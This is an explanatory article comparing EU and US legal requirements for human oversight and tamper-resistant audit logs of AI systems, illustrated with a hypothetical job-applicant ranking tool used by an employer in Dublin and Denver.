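# Human oversight and tamper-resistant audit logs for AI systems under EU and US rules

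## What are human oversight and tamper-resistant logs, and who must provide them?

Human oversight of an AI system means arrangements that let a named person understand, monitor, override or stop the system while it is in use. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what the system and its users did, which an organisation keeps for later checking. A person can correct a system only if they can see what it is doing, and outsiders need a reliable record to tell whether anyone corrected it. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States increasingly require both oversight and logs for AI systems that affect health, safety or rights, though US duties vary considerably by state and industry.

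Suppose an employer with offices in Dublin and Denver buys an AI system to screen job applications. The system reads each application, scores it and returns a ranked list. A recruiter in each office works down the list and decides whom to interview. The vendor developed the system and sells it under its own name, and the employer configured it and uses it every day. A popular vacancy draws more applications than the recruiter has time to read, so a low rank can rule out an applicant before anyone has read the application.

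### Three forms of oversight

The strictest arrangement is for a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a "human in the loop". In the Dublin office, the recruiter would open every application that the system proposes to reject and then confirm or reverse the rejection. This takes more time as the number of applications grows, and a recruiter with four hundred to get through may end up confirming every rejection without checking it.

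A second arrangement, called "human on the loop", lets the system act by itself while a person watches and can step in. The system would send rejections automatically, and the recruiter would follow a running summary of who is getting them. If the system suddenly began rejecting every applicant with a foreign degree, the recruiter could pause it. This takes far less labour per decision, but it works only if the warning signs are visible and the recruiter notices them in time and has a working way to stop the system.

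A person can also review decisions afterwards, for example when an unsuccessful applicant asks for a second look or an auditor samples last year's rejections. The reviewer can take as long as the case needs and can spot patterns that no single decision would reveal, but the employer may already have filled the job. Without records of the score, the version of the system that produced it and the recruiter's response, the reviewer can only guess at what happened.

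An organisation can combine all of these forms of oversight, and the laws do not all require the same one. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns human control while a system is in use, whereas Colorado's statute lets people seek human review after a decision against them.

### Four kinds of log

An entry in the employer's audit log might record that version 4.1 of the ranking system gave application 2217 a score of 38 out of 100 at 10:42 on 3 March. A later entry might record that the Denver recruiter moved the application to the interview list anyway at 15:10. Together, the entries are evidence that a person overrode the system, though the strength of that evidence depends on who could have changed them since.

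An ordinary log is a text file or database table that anyone with the right permissions, such as an administrator, can edit, often without leaving a trace. If an applicant complained of discrimination, for example, a manager with access could add one line recording a human review that never took place.

An append-only log accepts new entries but gives users no command for editing or deleting old ones. To fix a mistake, a user adds a correcting entry and the original remains. This prevents a manager with only user access from rewriting an old entry. It protects much less against an administrator who controls the underlying machine and can usually turn off the restriction or edit the stored file directly.

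WORM ("write once, read many") storage builds the restriction into the storage itself. Early versions used optical discs that a drive could physically write to only once. In most current versions, the storage service uses software to block every attempt to overwrite or delete a record until a set date. Depending on how the employer configures it, the block can also apply to the employer's own administrators.

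A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, whether or not anything prevents them. The usual method attaches a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of the data, to each entry and links the hashes in a chain, so that an altered entry no longer matches what comes after it. Someone could still destroy the log, but they could not easily change it without detection, provided that a checker has a trustworthy copy of the hashes to compare against.

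A log can have either property without the other. For example, a tamper-evident log can sit on an ordinary disk, and a WORM archive may contain no hashes. "Tamper-resistant" is the general term for records that are hard to change, that make changes detectable, or both.

Sellers of logging products often describe append-only databases, WORM archives and hash chains as "immutable". Taken literally, the word means that nobody can ever change the record, which is not true of any real log because retention periods run out, administrators hold special privileges, and disks can be destroyed. A buyer learns more by asking whom the record is secure against (the recruiter, the employer's IT department, the storage company) and for how long. These techniques also do not make an entry true. If the recruiter spends four seconds on a review and records it as careful, WORM storage will preserve the false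 entry.

### The EU: one law for many sectors

The EU's rules are mainly in one law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is a product-safety law, like the EU's rules on toys and lifts. The maker must show that the product meets set requirements before it goes on sale, and public authorities can take it off the market if it does not.

The Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its authority. In the applicant-ranking example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act can apply even if the vendor is based in Texas, because it covers companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market or whose AI outputs are used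 there, according to the law firm Cooley.

Most of the Act's demands, including the design-for-oversight rule in Article 14 and the automatic logging rule in Article 12, apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can fall into that category in two ways:

- **Annex I** covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The AI system must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product must be one that requires a third-party conformity assessment.
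- **Annex III** lists stand-alone uses in sensitive areas, among them employment, education, credit, law enforcement, biometrics and critical infrastructure.

Annex III covers software that ranks job applicants, because it names systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify for this exemption, and scoring applicants on their personal histories seems to require profiling them.

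The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. If a provider follows such a standard, and the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, the system is presumed to comply. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission requested the standards from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists a draft standard on logging as open for public comment until 20 August.

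### The EU's new dates, and the fine

Those delays are a large part of why the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. Six days before that, on 27 July, an amending law came into force: the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble blames the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The start dates are now:

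| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III (stand-alone uses, including recruitment) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (AI in regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates had not changed again by late November 2026. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November that the duty of certain Annex III deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights still starts on 2 December 2027.

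The amendment also narrowed the Annex I category. A component now performs a "safety function" only if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, although a component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts. Machinery is no longer under the main regime, and the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

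The treatment of older systems may matter more to the Dublin office than any of this. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. According to the EU's amendment, the exemption applies by type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline also covers later copies of the same unchanged product. If the vendor first sold its ranking system in the EU in 2025 and never significantly redesigns it, the employer could buy a copy in 2029 without the high-risk duties applying. It is unclear how often this will happen, since vendors update software constantly and regulators have yet to show what they consider a significant change. Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

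Under Article 99(4) of the Act, providers and deployers that breach the high-risk duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever amount is lower, and the amendment extends this rule to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies that have outgrown the small-business category but employ fewer than 750 people and stay within set financial limits.

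### The US: rules by sector, state and agency

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Federal duties come from laws on particular sectors, such as medical devices, health information and consumer credit, and many of those laws predate modern AI. The federal government also issues policies on how its own agencies use AI, but these do not bind private employers. States have written most of the rules aimed at automated decisions in general.

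In Denver, the relevant law is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, eleven months before the EU's rules apply to the Dublin office. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), and it replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including by ranking, and it protects job applicants, among others. The employer is again a deployer, while the vendor is a "developer", a role close to the EU's provider. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act's duties.

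Even within Colorado, coverage depends on the industry. The Colorado General Assembly exempted medical devices overseen by the federal Food and Drug Administration, and it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's existing rules on insurance algorithms. Health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law are largely exempt, except when they make employment decisions. A Denver hospital therefore has the full set of duties when it uses AI to rank nurses for a job, but few of them when it uses AI in treating patients.

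The same software can be regulated in Colorado but not in California. California's ADMT rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that a system falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter in Sacramento who did all this with the ranked list would take the system out of California's rules, but a recruiter in Denver who did the same would still be using a regulated system, because the ranking influences who gets an interview.

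A Trump administration executive order challenges state AI laws, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the employer must still have its Denver office ready by 1 January 2027.

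## What human oversight does EU law require?

EU law mostly requires that a person be able to correct an AI system, and in a few cases that a person approve a decision before it takes effect. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint suitable people to do it. Neither article binds the Dublin office until 2 December 2027, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already binds it. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that a computer makes without human involvement, and the EU's highest court has extended it to some scores that someone else later acts on.

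### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Digital Omnibus did not change this text; the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated version dated 27 July 2026, shows no amendments. The vendor must meet this duty before it sells the system. If its ranking screen gave the recruiter a list of names without scores, reasons or any way to change the order, diligence in the Dublin office could not make up for the design.

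Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore required in addition to good data and accurate output, so a vendor must still test whether its hiring system marks down women, even if it expects a recruiter to notice. Article 14(2) also covers foreseeable misuse, meaning uses outside the intended purpose that the provider could reasonably expect. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking warehouse staff can probably foresee that some customer will try it on managers.

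How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), illustrates the risks with a smart insulin pump. A faulty sensor misreads the patient's blood, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it because no doctor checked. But AESIA accepts that people often cannot intervene in every decision, and that trying to is not always desirable. The less control a person has over a system, the stricter the other checks need to be.

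Under Article 14(3), a provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a vendor of hiring software might program it to hold back a rejection until the recruiter has opened the application. Or it might state in the manual that no recruiter should review more than sixty applications a day, and leave the employer to enforce the limit. The manual instruction is cheaper, but the wording of Article 14(3) leaves unclear whether a vendor may choose it for a control that it could easily have built into the software.

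The Act's preamble indicates what lawmakers wanted from built-in oversight. According to the copy reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system should, where appropriate, have operating limits that it cannot override and respond to its human operator. It should also help the overseer judge whether, when and how to step in.

Article 14(4) then lists five abilities that the system must give to the people who oversee it:

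| Paragraph | The overseer must be able to | What this could mean in Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the system reads foreign qualifications poorly and can see when scores for them fall |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system tells them | The screen carries a reminder that a high score does not prove an applicant suitable |
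| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether 38 out of 100 is a percentile, a probability or neither |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter moves application 2217 to the interview list |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar | The recruiter pauses the ranking without losing applications or sending half a batch of rejections |

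The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A vendor could argue that a ranking tool needs no stop button beyond an option to sort the applications by date instead. Article 14 also requires awareness of automation bias, but whether that awareness helps people resist the bias is a question for experiments.

The list does not require the recruiter to open any particular application. A recruiter who accepts every ranking for a year does not break Article 14 by doing so, but an inspector might well ask whether the vendor's design made it practical to do anything else.

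### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) is the only paragraph of Article 14 that requires human approval before a deployer acts on a system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer and agrees with it adds very little.

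The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. A police force cannot exempt itself, but a country can pass a law that lets its police work with one reviewer. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

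Article 26(10) makes up for part of this. When police use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect, they need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are using it to first identify a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts. They may never base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output.

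### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight of an AI system to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. If the Dublin recruiter needs a manager's signature to interview someone the system ranked low, but not to reject them, the recruiter has little power to overrule the system. Support presumably includes time. The article sets no maximum caseload or minimum hours of training, and it lets the employer decide how to organise its staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. But a recruiter with one afternoon to review four hundred applications probably lacks the support the work requires.

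The employer must also monitor how the system performs, following the provider's instructions for use. If the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow those instructions, the employer must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and must suspend use. For example, if the recruiter notices that applicants over fifty-five almost never score above 40, moving a few of them to the interview list would not be enough. After a serious incident, the employer must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

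Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. An applicant who doesn't know about the ranking is unlikely to ask anyone to check it.

### Adding a reviewer does not change the class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category, and the cost of oversight, by promising that a human will always take the final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also use it as a ground for exemption. Such a promise can work under California's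 rules.

The reasoning seems sound. If vendors could escape the category by promising human review, they would also escape Article 14, and with it any duty to make that review work. However, an employer whose recruiters actually read every application gets no relief from the classification. It can only argue that its oversight measures should be lighter under the proportionality rule.

The guidelines apply this to a tool very similar to the one in Dublin. The example tool compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and produces scores and rankings, which recruiters can choose to review or override. The Commission treats it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision and could rank women or people with disabilities lower.

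Human involvement can still matter at the edges. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless there is proper human review;
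- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

How people work with the system can help show that its task is procedural or preparatory. Software that converts university degrees into standard categories, without giving any of them more weight, may be exempt, but software that scores how well an applicant fits the job is not. In the Commission's example, a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, unless it generates the qualifications itself. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that CV parsers and interview schedulers can also be exempt, but that the provider must document its assessment and register the system.

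The Commission comes close to defining a real review when it explains the third condition. "Proper" human review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer must consider the elements of the original assessment together with the system's result. The system should both flag the discrepancy it found and give information about it. This definition concerns one exemption and does not govern Article 14, but deployers could reasonably borrow it.

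In one of the draft's examples, an employer buys a second AI system to watch its recruiters and flag decisions that depart from company policy. If that system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them, and no exemption is available. The monitoring system is then itself high-risk and needs human oversight.

Vendors cannot avoid the rules by dividing a product into modules, because the Commission assesses components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2026) notes that this also applies to agentic systems, whose parts take linked actions towards a goal.

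All of this could still change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) states that there is no formal timetable for adoption. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which should be more useful for working out what "effectively" means in Article 14.

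### Turning the duty into something testable

Article 14 requires effective human oversight but does not specify how to measure effectiveness, which makes it difficult for an inspector to check a vendor's compliance from the text alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes standards as the intended source of guidance on compliance testing for regulators and companies. The relevant one is prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard. In December 2025, the plan was still to cover oversight in Part 1 of the series, together with logging and transparency, but by August 2026 oversight had its own part.

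The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, dated 7 August, gives a fair idea of the approach. It shows which topics the draft covers, but not what a provider must do to pass.

The draft begins with risk, with headings for identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe" and documenting the measures chosen. Making the reaction time explicit is useful because it varies so much between systems. A recruiter may have two days to catch a wrongful rejection before anyone sends it, while the operator of a system that balances an electricity grid may have less than a second. The draft also has a heading on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, so the drafters accept that no person can correct some systems in time. Another heading, "Overload and conflict", suggests that they have also considered people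 with too much to review, such as a recruiter with four hundred applications.

The draft then sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the Dublin office, retrospective review could be a monthly check of a sample of rejections, and an alert could warn the recruiter when the rejection rate for one group of applicants jumps. Continuous monitoring would need somebody to watch the rankings as they come in. The idea of approving each decision in advance appears separately, in the part on remote biometric identification, under a heading on technically preventing unreviewed matches. An adjacent heading covers keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

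Separate headings also cover the functions a person uses to intervene: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. Article 14 lists the first three in one sentence, but a tester needs to distinguish them. Disregarding a score means deciding without it. Overriding it could mean changing the system's "reject" to "interview", and reversing it could mean undoing a rejection that has already been sent, which requires different software.

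Two more headings relate to weak points in the Act. One covers testing for automation bias, which would go further than Article 14(4)(b), where the wording covers only awareness of it. The other, "limitations on residual risk", comes under the measures that a provider leaves to the deployer, and may restrict how much the provider can leave to them through instructions in a manual.

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the document as written mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. It is therefore more useful to the vendor than to the employer. The document is still a draft, so following it does not yet give a presumption of compliance.

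### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It does not require a person to oversee the system. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

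An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Consent is a poor basis in hiring because an applicant who needs the job is hardly free to refuse.

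A human reviewer does not change a system's class under the AI Act, but can determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If the Dublin recruiter actually makes the decision, it is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, having someone click "confirm" is not enough. The person must be able to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than a token gesture.

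A harder problem arises when one company produces the score and another acts on it. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

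The German court that referred the case saw a gap in that answer. If only the lender took a "decision", SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it, and the lender could not, because it did not know the logic. OQ would then have a right to an explanation that she could not get from either of them.

The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a probability of repayment is itself automated decision-making under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the result to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that companies could otherwise circumvent the article, and its observation that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

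The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning closely fits the ranked list. Suppose the recruiter interviews from the top fifty and never opens the applications below them. A person chose the interviewees, but the score alone excluded the applicant in place 300. The division of roles may differ from that in SCHUFA. A recruitment vendor often handles the data only on the employer's behalf, in which case the employer would answer for both the score and the rejection, though the result for the applicant would be the same.

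It remains unclear how much reliance counts as "strongly". The Court gave no percentage, and a commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what the phrase means in practice. The employer's records would be the natural evidence. If the recruiter rejected 396 of the 400 applicants who scored below 50, that suggests heavy reliance on the score but doesn't prove it, because a careful reader might have rejected most of the same people. Records of which applications the recruiter opened, and for how long, would be much better evidence.

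### What an applicant can ask to know

People can make little use of a right to contest a decision if they cannot find out how the organisation reached it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused to do so, saying that the company had already disclosed enough, although it had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

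When CK challenged that refusal, a second Austrian court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

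The Court of Justice held that a person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as an explanation in place of disclosure of the algorithm. A formula with two hundred weights would be useless to applicant 2217, who could instead dispute a statement that the system counted four years of relevant experience where the vacancy asked for six, and gave no credit for a degree it could not classify.

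Companies can no longer refuse to explain a score simply by claiming trade secrets, as both SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had tried to do. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must go to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. An employer may owe an applicant an explanation of a score that it did not calculate and does not understand, so its contract with the vendor should entitle it to the necessary information.

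In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by recasting the right as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. This would remove a serious obstacle for an employer that wants the system to send rejections by itself, since a recruiter could always read the applications instead, even if that took longer. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI and will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU both adopt it.

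### Platform work: decisions reserved for people

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, goes further for couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees.

Like Article 26 of the AI Act, the directive requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. The AI Act gives no such protection to a Dublin recruiter whose manager thinks they override the ranking too often. Platforms must provide enough staff for oversight, and at least every two years they must evaluate how automated decisions affect the people concerned,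 with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, and may have to modify the system or stop using it.

A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person at the platform. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker may then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

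Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these duties into national law, so what a courier in Dublin can demand from a platform depends on the Irish rules that implement the directive. Many platforms will eventually have to comply with the AI Act too, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat systems as high-risk if they allocate delivery slots according to workers' reliability or set drivers' pay partly from passenger ratings.

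## What human oversight does US law require?

US lawmakers and agencies require human oversight for particular decisions, such as hiring or the denial of medical care, and for particular users, such as federal agencies and the armed forces. No single US law gives people a general right to have a human check an automated decision. The oversight duties also differ in timing. A health insurer in California needs a clinician's judgment before it can deny care as medically unnecessary. An employer in Denver can reject an applicant first and must provide a human review only if the applicant asks for one.

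### Colorado: a review on request

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 will cover decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The legislature replaced the duties of care and risk assessments in the state's 2024 act with notices (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The new act gives people a right to human review only after an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection or materially worse terms.

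The Denver employer must first tell applicants that it uses the ranking system. Under the text the Colorado General Assembly passed, a prominent notice on the careers page would probably be enough. After a rejection, the employer has 30 days to send a plain-language account of the decision and the system's role in it, and to explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human review. The right to correct does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant could add a missing year of work experience but could not demand a change in a score from 38 to 60.

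Rules that Attorney General Phil Weiser adopted under the act on 19 November add deadlines. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter that quotes the adopted text, reports that an employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. The rules were not yet final on 3 December.

If the employer rejects someone on 1 March 2027, sends the explanation on 31 March, and the applicant asks for a review on 5 April, the answer is due by 20 May, eighty days after the rejection. By then somebody else probably has the job, and the statute does not require the employer to keep it open. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department has since revised, paused the adverse outcome during the review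 "where possible". A pause is easier for a landlord ending a lease than for an employer who must fill a job quickly.

### When a ranking "materially influences" a decision

These duties apply only if the system "materially influences" the decision. Under the statute, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Clerical uses do not count, nor does software that only summarises or organises information for a human to review. A vendor could probably take its product outside the act by giving the recruiter a neutral summary of each application instead of scores and a ranking.

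Outsiders struggle to prove that a score affected an outcome because the employer usually holds all the evidence. Under the attorney general's Rule 6.2, as Staney quotes it, the state therefore presumes material influence if the system produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. Once the Denver recruiter has looked at the ranked list, the employer has to show that the ranking did not materially influence the decision.

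The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. It might show that this person independently analysed substantial information besides the output and had reasonable time, authority and expertise to do so. Past decisions that went against the output also help. In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at each candidate's score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. An employer cannot rebut the presumption if its manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

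The Denver recruiter falls between the two. The employer might rebut the presumption for the fifty applicants whose files the recruiter read closely, but it can't make that argument for the people further down whose applications nobody opened.

Business groups object that the state is confusing agreement with influence. An October draft of the rules presumed that a system had influenced a decision if the reviewer had seen its output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the system, so a more accurate system would trigger the presumption more often. Crenshaw also argued that employers would have less reason to pay for human review if it did not take them outside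 the act.

Crenshaw is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. But a recruiter who has already seen a score of 38 cannot easily say what they would have thought without it, and an outsider has even less evidence. The presumption puts the burden on the employer, which can keep records. An employer that fails to rebut it owes notices and reviews but has not been found guilty of discrimination. A more practical worry is that an employer could manufacture evidence by telling its recruiters to overrule the ranking occasionally.

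By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in asking the department for stronger rules at the time of its October hearing.

### What the reviewer must do

The statute defines "meaningful human review" by the reviewer's powers and conduct. The employer must designate someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and that person must:

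- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

In the Denver office, primary evidence presumably means the application itself. The vendor must give the employer instructions for monitoring the system and, where applicable, for reviewing its decisions, but need not reveal source code or model weights.

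Crenshaw wrote that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, and criticised the October draft for demanding more. That account leaves out half of the definition. A trained manager who glanced at the score and confirmed the rejection would not meet the full definition, even though they would meet the part Crenshaw describes.

The August draft was much more detailed, though the adopted rules may differ. Under the draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The draft barred senior managers from steering the reviewer and required the employer to protect the reviewer from retaliation. It also barred the use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to assist in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules keep a ban of this kind. That ban might not cover everything that people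 call AI, because the statute's definition of ADMT excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or translate information for review.

The draft also distinguished between checking the system and checking the person's case. If the request suggests that the software malfunctioned, the reviewer can have it corrected and run the decision again. If the software lacked important information, the reviewer should look at what the person has supplied. In one example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and the review ends there. This is hard to reconcile with the statute. A system that works as designed can still be wrong about a person, and the statute's duty to consider primary evidence has no exception for such systems.

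An applicant can write a much better request for review after seeing the score. The October draft treated a person's final score or rank as personal data that the employer must disclose on request. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. That risk seems remote when one applicant has one score, but more serious if hundreds of applicants pool theirs.

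### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

The employer must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. How the phrase is interpreted may determine how useful the right is in hiring, where a single vacancy can produce hundreds of rejections. If 350 rejected applicants each asked for a review and each review took twenty minutes, the reviews for that one job would take about 117 hours of staff time, or roughly three working weeks.

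The August draft listed factors to weigh, including the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of looking at the evidence, the cost of the review, the employer's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. An employer that refused a review would have to justify the refusal with specific evidence. The draft presumed a review to be reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, unless the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The draft's example is a low-income tenant whose landlord declines to renew the lease. Missing out on one job among many probably would not qualify, so most applicants would have to rely on the listed factors.

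### Enforcement, and the attempts to stop it

If a violation looks curable, the attorney general must notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the problem, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the act, but they can sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, and compliance with the act is no defence.

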